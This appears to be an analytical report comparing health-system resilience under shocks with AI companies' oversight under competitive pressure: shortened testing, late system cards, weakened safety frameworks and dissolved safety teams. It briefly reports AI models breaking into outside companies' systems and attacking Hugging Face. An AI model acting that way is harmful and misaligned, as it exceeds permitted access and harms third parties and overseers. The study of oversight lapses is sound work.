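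In *Exploring health system resilience during the COVID-19 pandemic in Sweden*, Maresch, Fridell and colleagues (2025) used national registers from 2018 to 2022 to compare two cancers that doctors find in different ways. Doctors find cervical cancer largely through screening, and oesophageal cancer when patients come in with symptoms, usually severe ones. Diagnoses of both fell at the start of the pandemic. Oesophageal cancer diagnoses began to recover within a few months, but cervical cancer diagnoses stayed low, and a later rise was too small to make up for the cases missed earlier.

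Thirteen Swedish regions paused the screening completely and five more reduced it, so the drop was not caused by women being afraid to attend. Some regions, including Stockholm, began offering home sampling in July 2020. The comparison covers only two cancers, but it comes from one country with good records, which removes many of the differences that complicate international studies.

### Why HIV treatment kept going

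The best available explanation for why HIV treatment held steady is that many patients no longer needed to visit a clinic often. Before the pandemic, HIV programmes had begun to let people collect their drugs in the community, sometimes with only two appointments a year. Arsenault and colleagues say this "might explain" why treatment held up. They did not compare areas with and without such schemes, so their explanation remains a reasonable guess.

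Earlier evidence from Ebola fits the guess fairly well, because HIV treatment was not always stable then. Brolin Ribacke, Saulnier and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of the West Africa Ebola Virus Disease on Health-Care Utilization*, reviewed studies of individual clinics:

- In Macenta, Guinea, an HIV clinic offered the same services throughout 2014. HIV tests still fell by 46% and new tuberculosis diagnoses by 53%, while follow-up visits by HIV patients fell by only 11%.
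- At a hospital in Conakry, the capital of Guinea, the share of patients who had stopped coming for their HIV treatment rose from 0% to 42% between April and December 2014.
- At one of two HIV clinics in Monrovia, weekly visits abruptly fell by 59%.

In some crises, people with HIV do not keep up their treatment even though their lives depend on it. How they get their drugs and whether they trust the clinic probably both matter.

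The choice of measure also makes HIV treatment look more resilient. Diabetes and high blood pressure need lifelong care too, yet in-person visits for one or both fell by more than 20% in six of the ten countries that Arsenault and colleagues studied. Several countries had moved prescriptions online or delivered drugs to people's homes, so some patients missing from the diabetes figures were presumably still taking their medicine. The HIV figures count people on treatment, so a patient with several months of pills at home is still counted without a visit.

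### The 2025 cut in American health aid

On 20 January 2025 the US government froze foreign aid, and stop-work orders soon followed. The freeze applied to the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR), which was supporting treatment for about 20.6 million people, according to *Impact of US government funding freezes on the HIV response*. A waiver in February let some "life-saving" HIV services resume. *Effects of Stop‐Work orders on HIV testing, treatment and programmes for prevention* reports that a court order allowed programmes funded by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to reopen on 11 February, while most of those funded by USAID, the American aid agency, received termination notices.

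This shock is closer to some AI cases than an epidemic is, because the services lost money, staff and permission to work, and nobody had a new disease to fear.

In *The Impact of the United States Foreign Aid Freeze*, Honermann, Grimsrud and colleagues (2026) analysed records from 31,628 clinics and community sites. The number of people on HIV treatment was only 1% lower in July–September 2025 than a year before. But over the full year to September 2025, HIV tests fell by 18%, new diagnoses by 25%, and the number of people starting PrEP, a drug that prevents HIV infection, by 33%. PEPFAR lost about 62,500 front-line health workers, or 24% of the total.

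Honermann and colleagues published quarterly counts that track the recovery. The table compares each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier. "Steady clinics" are the 71.5% of sites that reported in every quarter. Community sites mostly do outreach.

| | Oct–Dec 2024 (before the freeze) | Jan–Mar 2025 | Apr–Jun 2025 | Jul–Sep 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People on treatment, steady clinics | +1% | −1% | 0% | 0% |
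| HIV tests, steady clinics | +7% | −15% | −6% | −8% |
| New diagnoses, steady clinics | −12% | −21% | −9% | −9% |
| People starting treatment, steady clinics | −11% | −26% | −15% | −12% |
| HIV tests, community sites | −2% | −52% | −46% | −61% |
| New diagnoses, community sites | −11% | −60% | −40% | −29% |

New diagnoses at the steady clinics were already falling by 12% a year before the freeze, perhaps because fewer people were catching HIV. The 9% fall in the last quarter may therefore be close to what would have happened anyway, though a single quarter is a weak baseline. Testing, however, had been growing by 7% a year and ended up 8% lower, so it was still well below its earlier trend.

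Community testing did not recover at all, but about 3.7% of community tests led to a new diagnosis in July–September 2025, compared with 2.0% a year earlier. Detection therefore fell proportionally less than testing. Staff may have aimed the remaining tests at people with a higher risk, or the sites that closed may have found few cases.

The number of people on treatment understates the damage because it is a running total that changes slowly. In a normal quarter, people starting treatment made up about 2% of all patients at the steady clinics, so the total would have fallen by only about 2% if those clinics had stopped taking new patients for three months. Honermann and colleagues conclude that treatment coverage alone is not enough to judge whether a programme is resilient.

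Existing patients mostly stayed on treatment, although shortly after the freeze 86% of the organisations that ran PEPFAR programmes expected their clients to lose access within a month. The waiver helped, and many governments reassigned staff to keep treatment going. The waiver also covered HIV testing, but it was evidently not enough to sustain a service that had lost its staff, and testing still fell. *Impact of US government funding freezes on the HIV response* attributes the continuing disruption to slow authorisations and uncertainty about money.

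The records also have gaps. The steady clinics are by definition the ones that kept reporting. Another 3.9% of sites, which had been treating about 442,000 people, stopped reporting in 2025, and it is unknown whether those people stayed in treatment. New sites reported about 371,000 patients, some of whom may be the same people. In April 2026, the US government officially published 2025 figures for only the last quarter. Outsiders know about the low point in early 2025 because someone had released the other three quarters by mistake.

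Later evidence suggests that treatment has continued to hold up better than prevention. UNAIDS's *Ending AIDS starts with access* (November 2026) reports that 32.1 million people worldwide are on treatment. International HIV aid fell by 18% in 2025, and community organisations were among the first to lose funding. Global Issues' *Decades of gains against AIDS could unravel as HIV funding dries up* (2026) reports a funding gap of $4.3 billion and describes prevention as the hardest hit. These totals don't show whether testing returned to its earlier trend in 2026. Luke and Konah's *Impact of PEPFAR Funding Cuts on HIV Programme Performance and Outcomes* (2026) reports that South Africa lost more than 8,000 PEPFAR-supported health workers.

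### Do services that look for hidden problems fall furthest?

Detection fell much further than treatment of existing patients at the HIV clinic in Macenta, in the ten-country COVID-19 study and after the aid cuts. The Swedish comparison of two cancers suggests the same pattern. We would expect this because a clinic has a list of its HIV patients and can see when one misses a visit, and patients have a strong reason to complain if their drugs run out. A woman with an undetected cancer doesn't know what she loses when managers cancel her screening appointment to free up staff, and no one is visibly worse off that month.

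Liberia does not fit this pattern. First antenatal visits, which largely check for problems the mother may not know about, fell the least of the ten services. Treatment for malaria and respiratory infections, which people seek because they feel ill, fell by over 60%. Wilhelm and Helleringer likewise found that inpatient care fell the most, by an average of 44%. People seem to avoid clinics even when they are sick if they believe they could catch Ebola there, so whether a service looks for disease or treats it matters less.

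Vaccination in Mexico is another exception. During the first months of COVID-19, vaccination with BCG, which protects against tuberculosis, fell by 95%, while second doses of measles vaccine rose by 2%, even though both vaccines, like screening, are for people who feel well.

Babies get BCG at birth, but Mexico's social security institute had turned many of its hospitals into COVID-19 centres and sent pregnant women to private hospitals. *Overcoming disruptions in essential health services during the COVID-19 pandemic in Mexico* describes a national policy of putting severe COVID-19 cases first and limiting other care. The second measles dose was due at age six at the time, according to *Nineteen-Year Evidence on Measles–Mumps–Rubella Immunization in Mexico*, so it did not depend on maternity wards.

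This can't be the whole explanation. Births in health facilities fell by no more than about a third in any of the ten countries, so missing births cannot account for a 95% fall in BCG vaccination. The later age for measles vaccination also doesn't explain why it rose slightly when families were supposed to stay at home. Still, two vaccines in the same country, under the same rules, had opposite results, so the purpose of a service can't be the only thing that decides whether it continues.

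The health evidence therefore supports a weaker version of the pattern. Services that detect hidden problems are easy to postpone and tend to drop sharply when managers are short of staff or money. But a detection service can keep running if it has its own staff and its own way of reaching people, and treatment can collapse if patients are afraid to go where it is provided.

### What may carry over to AI oversight

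Dangerous-capability evaluations and most monitoring of internal use resemble health screening, since they look for problems nobody has reported. Incident response is more like emergency care, because someone has already noticed that something is wrong. If AI companies behave like health systems, a company under strain will postpone evaluations well before it stops responding to incidents, and it will probably see no immediate harm from the delay. This prediction is based on health studies, none of which tested it on AI. A researcher could check it by counting evaluations and incident investigations separately before and after a crisis.

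The problem with counting people on HIV treatment probably applies to AI oversight too. A company could report that its safety framework covers all of its released models, and this figure would stay at 100% even if its staff had stopped looking for new kinds of dangerous behaviour. The number of previously unknown problems that testers find each quarter would be more sensitive. But it could fall because testers are doing less or because the models have improved, just as HIV diagnoses can fall because of fewer tests or fewer infections.

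Health systems also offer hints about what keeps detection going. Chile's midwives could keep working partly because nobody moved them to COVID-19 wards. The AI equivalent would be evaluators whom managers cannot reassign to handle an incident. Drug collection outside the clinic worked with very few appointments, and a monitoring system that runs without someone approving each check might have a similar advantage.

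However, the size of the health losses is a poor guide to how much AI testing would fall in a crisis. A large part of those losses, especially in Liberia, came from patients staying away, whereas a company's own testers already have access to its models. A 60% fall in clinic visits is therefore no reason to expect a 60% fall in evaluations. Outside testing is a partial exception, because an independent evaluator can usually test an unreleased model only if the developer provides it. If the developer stops providing models, much as patients stopped visiting clinics, the evaluator's output will fall even if the evaluator keeps all of its staff and money.

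An AI company can also cause its own shock. Governments made COVID-19 disruption worse through lockdowns, but they were responding to a virus and generally wanted other health services to continue. A company can bring forward a release date or break up a safety team without any outside event, and it may benefit, since less testing means an earlier launch. This also makes the effect of a shock harder to measure, because comparing output before and after requires that the shock's timing not depend on how the service was already doing, and a company might choose to cut testing when testing was already going badly.

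A return to the old level of output is also a weaker sign of recovery in AI oversight than in cervical screening. The number of women due for screening changes little from year to year, but more capable AI models may need more tests, or different ones. The closest health parallel is malaria in Liberia, where need rose while services were down. However, the lapse in services probably caused some of that increase, whereas AI capabilities would keep rising even if oversight never lapsed.

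Finally, patients who avoided public clinics in Monrovia could often give birth in a private one. But if an AI company stops monitoring its internal use, no other organisation can take over the monitoring without its permission. The average loss of oversight across the industry might then look small even if the company with the most dangerous model had no working oversight.

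## Does competition between AI companies shorten safety testing?

A company that delays a finished model by a month for more testing loses a month of sales and may lose some customers to a rival. These losses are immediate, but the benefit is uncertain because the tests may find nothing. If the tests do prevent a disaster, most of the people they protect will have no connection with the company. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by pressing ahead whatever the other does, although both would prefer that everyone held back.

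A dangerous release can also hurt the company itself, through lawsuits, lost customers or new laws, which gives it a reason to keep testing. How much a race reduces testing depends on the size of these harms and of the gains from releasing sooner.

### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman used a simple model to calculate how much safety competing teams would give up. Each of n teams has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and µ. Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI, which works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

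A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e = 1, the team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that one team considers cutting its safety level by a small amount, ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/µ.
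- It already had a 1/n chance of winning, and that win is now riskier. The expected loss is ε/n.

Teams stop cutting safety when the gain from cutting further equals the loss. This happens at s = µ/(e × n), or at total safety (s = 1) if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses s = 1/2, and the chance of a disaster is 50%. With five teams and the same µ and e, it is 80%.

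Both teams would prefer that both had chosen total safety, which would have given each a 50% chance of winning safely instead of 25%. Neither can bring this about alone, because a team that raises only its own safety level mostly makes the other team more likely to win.

The paper's formulas also cover teams that know more. The table gives the chance of a disaster with µ = 1.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
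|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous than complete ignorance does. When every company's capability is public, the leader can take only as many safety precautions as its lead allows, so a close rival leaves it little room for safety. AI companies publish benchmark scores and have a fair idea of where their rivals stand, so their situation is closer to full public knowledge than to complete ignorance.

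The model's results depend mostly on three assumptions. The first is that cutting safety buys a lot of speed. The danger shrinks as capability matters more to winning, and with two ignorant teams and e = 1 it disappears once µ reaches 2. The second is that there is a single race with a single winner, whereas real companies release models every few months and can make money in second place. The third is that no customer, court or regulator punishes a reckless winner. The percentages are therefore not forecasts for the AI industry, but the model does give a reason to expect less testing when there are more rivals, when losing matters more to them, and when skipping tests saves more time.

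### OpenAI's testing times

The best-known evidence of shorter testing is a Financial Times report from April 2025. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* recounts that OpenAI had allowed six months for testing GPT-4, its main model of 2023, but was now giving testers days, sometimes less than a week. One current tester called this "reckless". The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that the shortened tests were for o3 and that, according to the Financial Times's sources, OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI.

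Some of the complaints were about what the tests covered. OpenAI had committed to checking whether its models could help to make biological weapons. Such checks can involve fine-tuning a model (training it further on specialised data) to see what a determined user could get out of it. The Financial Times found that the company had done this fine-tuning only with older, less capable models. A former technical employee also criticised OpenAI for testing "checkpoints", versions of a model from before training has finished.

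OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, who then led its safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Cutting the test period from six months to one week shortens it by about 96%, but that figure doesn't measure how much testing was done. The comparison also covers only two models and relies on anonymous sources. GPT-4's test period may have been unusually long, and without figures for the models in between, nobody can establish what trend to expect. The missing tests of fine-tuned versions are stronger evidence of a lapse, because OpenAI had said it would run them and automation doesn't explain their omission. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that the company's new framework that month dropped the promise to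 test fine-tuned versions.

### Can faster tests be as good?

OpenAI's explanation is reasonable for some kinds of tests. A computer can put thousands of questions to a model overnight. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes "scalable evaluations" and checks that they measure the right things.

In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. The company reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it built an automated system, compared it with the bounties it ran from April to September, and met the goal in October, almost three months early. Anthropic was assessing its own work, and the result concerns attacks on safeguards, not tests of what a model can do. Still, it shows automation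 replacing hundreds of people at a task that used to be slow.

More frequent testing isn't always better. According to the change history in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company doubled the interval between full assessments in October 2024, from three months of accumulated improvements to six. Counting evaluations alone would make this look like a decline in testing, but the company said the shorter interval had pushed teams to run frequent evaluations at the expense of more comprehensive ones and better methods.

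Other tests are hard to speed up. In its announcement of version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) says it supported a large laboratory trial of whether its models help people with biological work. The results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Fast releases can therefore weaken oversight even if nobody cancels a test.

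To separate automation from corner-cutting, researchers would need to know the following for each release:

- when a near-final model was ready, when testing began and ended, and how many staff hours it took;
- which version the testers had, and whether they fine-tuned it;
- what share of deliberately planted problems the tests caught;
- which serious problems came to light after release, and whether a longer test would have found them.

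A company could check whether faster tests are as good as slower ones by having a second team keep testing a released model for several months. If the second team rarely finds anything serious, the short test was probably good enough. The timing of any decline in testing time would also help explain it, because better tools should shorten testing gradually, while competition should shorten it most in the weeks after a rival's launch. However, a gradual decline would fit either explanation, since competitive pressure can also build slowly. No company has published figures like these for a series of models, so the claim that faster tests are equally good remains unproven.

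### Late and missing system cards

Release dates and system cards are public, so late or missing cards are easier to establish. In the first half of 2025 OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, weeks before publishing its system card. In April it released GPT-4.1 without a card, saying it was not a frontier model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, describing the release as experimental, and published the model card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July and published a model card dated 20 August, six weeks later.

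OpenAI and Google had both voluntarily committed to publishing safety information about their frontier models, so they fell short of their own commitments when they published it late for Deep Research and Gemini. It is less clear whether OpenAI fell short with GPT-4.1, because the company decided for itself which models its commitment covered.

Model cards for later releases came out more promptly. In November 2025 Google published a model card for Gemini 3 Pro at launch, along with a report on its tests for dangerous capabilities, and xAI published a card for Grok 4.1 on the day of release. Publication recovered within a few months at both companies. But a card published on launch day can still lack detail, and a late card doesn't prove that the tests were late. The dates also don't show why a company was late. It may have rushed the launch, or it may have given paperwork a low priority.

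### Falling transparency scores

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the closest thing to a yearly series. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose, from the data they train on to how people use their models. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* gives an average score of 37 for ten developers in October 2023. The average rose to 58 for 14 developers in 2024, then fell to 40 for 13 developers in 2025, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31.

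The fall in the average score overstates the decline in transparency. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, says the 2025 edition was the first to change the indicators and made several of them stricter. That edition also added four companies, which scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without them, the 2025 average would be about 49, so they account for roughly half of the drop, before allowing for companies that left the index. The stricter indicators may account for much of the rest.

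The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, and the new indicators don't directly affect that figure. Anthropic and Mistral both prepared their own reports in 2024, but the researchers had to compile the two companies' 2025 reports.

Competition does not easily explain this pattern. IBM and Writer, which are in the same industry, raised their scores significantly, and IBM reached 95. Stanford HAI concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, not on industry-wide incentives. Companies that sell to other businesses were also considerably more transparent, perhaps because business customers ask for documentation. For these companies, competition may encourage disclosure. The index also covers far more than safety, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean less testing.

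### Rewriting the rules

A company can also reduce its obligations by changing its safety framework. OpenAI did this in April 2025 by adding a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and assess that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

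The last condition is weak, because a company can easily have stronger safeguards than a rival that has almost none. The promise to acknowledge any change publicly is more useful, because outsiders would know when the change was made. The same revision also narrowed the framework's scope. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

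Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy more often, and the policy's published history makes the changes easy to follow. "ASL-3" in the table is a set of safeguards against model theft and misuse for chemical and biological weapons.

| Version | What Anthropic removed or loosened | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Three-month interval between full assessments; fixed rules on how to test | Threshold for models that speed up AI research; reports on capabilities and safeguards |
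| 2.1, March 2025 | Promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 protection against sophisticated insiders | Nothing comparable |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Promise to pause if safeguards fell short; promise of stronger security whatever rivals do | Regular Risk Reports; public safety goals; outside review in some cases |
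| 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | Access to fully unredacted Risk Reports for all regular-clearance staff (now at least 200 employees) | Power for an oversight trust to request outside review; disclosure of redactions |

AI companies gave reasons other than competition for most of the changes before 2026. Anthropic said, for example, that fixed test methods went out of date, and that the threats ASL-3 addressed didn't justify defending against sophisticated insiders. But Anthropic's policy already had an "escape clause" for competition, which Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace back to the first version. That version allowed weaker restrictions in an extreme emergency caused by a reckless competitor. The second version broadened this to any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

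Anthropic justified the changes in Version 3.0 mainly by pointing to competition. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The new version replaced this with plans that Anthropic will follow whatever other companies do, and more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

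The company gave other reasons too. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had moved slowly, and no company could achieve some of the strongest security measures alone. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because the consequences of doing so were burdensome. Karnofsky, who led the revision, notes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company had always kept the right to change its commitments if others didn't adopt similar ones.

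Williams and Freund were unhappy with the revision at first but came to see it more favourably. They think Anthropic was unlikely to have paused anyway, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would break. They point out that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. Their main worry is that other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports.

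They also identify what may be the most important change, which is that Anthropic now starts from a lower standard and will raise it if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead. Previously, it started from a high standard and could lower it if rivals did less. In version 3.4, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model if it is clearly ahead, or if all its close competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. It makes no such promise for a close race against careless rivals, the situation Armstrong and colleagues describe. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases, but that leaves the decision to its judgement when the pressure is greatest.

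METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had given METR a private version of the report, and readers of a system card would have struggled to reach that conclusion. This kind of outside scrutiny can make a company's judgement more accurate, though METR can't stop a release.

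### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

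The statement appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into outside companies' systems. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a signature count that comes to about 10% of staff at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and its DeepMind laboratory. He also notes that SpaceX, which owns xAI, was conspicuously absent.

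Armstrong and colleagues suggest that an agreement of this kind could move teams in the race model away from the dangerous equilibrium. But each company would need to verify that the others were complying, and one capable company outside the agreement could still win by cutting safety. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed, also mentions antitrust law, which restricts what competitors may agree to. These problems help explain why the signatories turned to the government.

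Some critics saw the letter as a step towards international tyranny, while Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought its wording far too soft for the danger. Nobody has built the tools yet, so neither criticism shows whether they would work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes Anthropic's plan for a policy proposal on the pace of research, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out voluntary steps by Anthropic and principles for legislation. The letter doesn't bind any company, so it may have changed opinions more than companies' incentives.

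### A shock or a chronic stress?

The record fits chronic stress better than a series of shocks, although this varies by oversight function. Late system cards look most like a shock followed by a recovery, since Google and xAI were publishing on time again by November 2025. The public evidence on how long testing takes is a single comparison between 2023 and 2025, which isn't enough to tell whether testing time ever recovered.

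The changes to the rules have lasted longest. Anthropic's policy page, updated on 2 December 2026, still lists version 3.4 as current, and the company has not restored its promise to pause. No particular launch by a rival prompted the removal of that promise. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which it would have to pause while careless rivals went ahead, had not yet arisen. The company lowered the commitment because it expected a race, not because of a sudden event from which it could later recover.

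This also makes the loss hard to see, because a company that lowers its own requirement will meet it more easily. Researchers should therefore compare current practice with both the oldest and the latest published versions of a framework. They should also record what companies have added, since Anthropic now publishes more about its internal models than it did under its stricter promises.

Competition does not always keep companies from pausing. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its work over safety concerns, although Anthropic had just said that it had no need to and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. The race model does not account for a leader that stops because it is worried about its own AI. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* quotes Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety organisation Fathom, as saying that the length and strength of such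 efforts will depend on market pressures and on how hard it is to verify a model's alignment. If he is right, better tests could weaken the effect of competition by letting companies establish more quickly that their models are safe.

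## What happens to safety work when staff leave or a team is dissolved?

OpenAI has dissolved three safety teams since 2024. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had dissolved a fourth, which OpenAI denies. Other AI companies have lost safety staff too, but OpenAI is the best-documented case. Finding out whether oversight lapsed requires checking who took over the teams' work and whether OpenAI kept publishing evaluations and system cards.

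### OpenAI's safety teams since 2024

| Date | What changed | Where the people and the work went |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI dissolved Superalignment after both its leaders left | Some members did similar research in other teams |
| October 2024 | OpenAI dissolved AGI Readiness as its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned | Economic research went to the chief economist, some projects to a new Mission Alignment team, and the other staff to various teams |
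| February 2026 | OpenAI dissolved Mission Alignment after 16 months | Members took other roles; its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and resigned in July |
| July 2026 | OpenAI merged safety into research, and Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems, left | Saachi Jain became interim head, under a new vice president of research and safety, Mia Glaese |
| End of July 2026 | OpenAI split up the Preparedness team, according to the Financial Times | Senior staff in existing teams took over each area of risk |

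OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in 2023 to study how to control AI systems more capable than people, and pledged it 20% of the company's computing power. When Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, left, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). According to The Obsolete Newsletter, Fortune later found that the team had never received the promised computing power. If so, the work fell short of what was promised well before OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, and dating the lapse from the dissolution would place it too late.

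OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised the company on whether it was ready for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Brundage's farewell message to colleagues explained where the team's work would go, which the public usually isn't told. A policy researcher who had worked with Brundage on dangerous-capability evaluations left soon afterwards and mentioned the team's dissolution, so breaking up a team can lead to further departures.

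Some of the work then lost its team a second time, when OpenAI dissolved Mission Alignment. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the members had new roles. That confirmation did not cover the projects the team had inherited from AGI Readiness.

These three teams mostly did research and gave advice, and OpenAI could have abandoned all of that work and still published every system card on time. System cards are therefore a poor guide to whether the work continued.

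Preparedness is a better test, because its job was to evaluate models for catastrophic risks before release and it had several leaders in a short time. Aleksander Mądry set up the team in 2023, and OpenAI reassigned him in July 2024 (first reported by Palazzolo in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*). Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, then moved to healthcare AI in the spring of 2025. A spokesperson then told Obsolete that several teams shared the preparedness work and that the Safety Advisory Group had taken over all governance.

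OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card a few weeks after Candela moved, but it had already released Deep Research before its card in February, when Candela was still in charge. The promise to test fine-tuned models also disappeared that spring, though Candela had been closely involved in preparing the new framework, according to the spokesperson. A gap in leadership therefore doesn't explain these failures very well. Competition or a deliberate change of policy could have caused them with the leader still in place.

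### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report that OpenAI shut down its Preparedness team at the end of July 2026, weeks after OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. Senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with separate people responsible for biological risk and cybersecurity, and nobody seems to have lost a job. Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired from Anthropic in February to run Preparedness, moved to studying AI that improves itself.

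OpenAI told the same outlet on 18 August, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

The two accounts largely agree on where the work went, but disagree on whether specialists in different teams who share a manager still count as a team. In April 2025, OpenAI had already described the work as spread across several teams, so "disbanded" may overstate the July change.

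Under either account, dangerous-capability evaluations continued. OpenAI found in August that its next model had reached the "Critical" cybersecurity level, and GPT-6 Astra's system card, published after the change, included dangerous-capability tests. It is harder to establish whether the tests were as thorough as before, because a system card describes the tests a company ran, not those an intact team would have added.

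Splitting safety work by subject makes it easier to miss risks that depend on two capabilities together. In February 2026, safety experts accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model at the "High" cybersecurity level, without the required protections against misbehaviour in internal use. According to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, OpenAI replied that the rule applied only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. A cybersecurity specialist and an autonomy specialist could each do their own job well and still miss the combination. Jain or the Safety Advisory Group could combine their results, but someone has to be assigned to do so.

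### Do safety staff leave faster than other staff?

The best-known turnover figure comes from a single former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports his estimate that only about 16 of some 30 people working on AGI safety remained by August, a loss of about 47% in eight months. Kokotajlo had been gone for four of those months, so part of the count was presumably second-hand. The figure covers people working on the long-term risks of AGI, not those working on the safety of OpenAI's existing products.

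For a rough comparison, The Obsolete Newsletter checked four papers that Brundage had co-authored in 2019 and 2020. Of the 29 authors who were then at OpenAI, five were still there in October 2024. If they left at a steady rate, between a quarter and a third of those remaining left each year, which is much slower than the loss Kokotajlo described. But the group was small, some authors may be counted twice, and it isn't a sample of ordinary staff. It also included several people who left together to found Anthropic.

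The safety departures at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 were part of a wider upheaval, although that doesn't make the loss to safety work any smaller. Business Insider counted 12 executives who had left that year by August, including the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) attributes the recent changes mainly to strategy ahead of a stock market listing, and quotes one source who saw them as an overdue removal of underperformers.

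Length of service is also a misleading measure of turnover. David Robinson, a member of OpenAI's safety team who resigned in October 2026, claimed to be "among the longest-tenured employees" after three and a half years there, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). Rapid hiring could explain this without high turnover. OpenAI grew from about 770 employees to 1,700 in the year to October 2024 alone, so most of its staff would have been new even if nobody had left.

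Evidence from other companies is thinner:

- Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter warning that "the world is in peril", according to Intelligibberish's *The People Paid to Keep AI Safe Are Quitting in Droves* (2026). It adds that safety staff left OpenAI and xAI in the same week.
- A former xAI engineer sued the company in June 2026, as Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports. The engineer now runs a think tank on AI safety.
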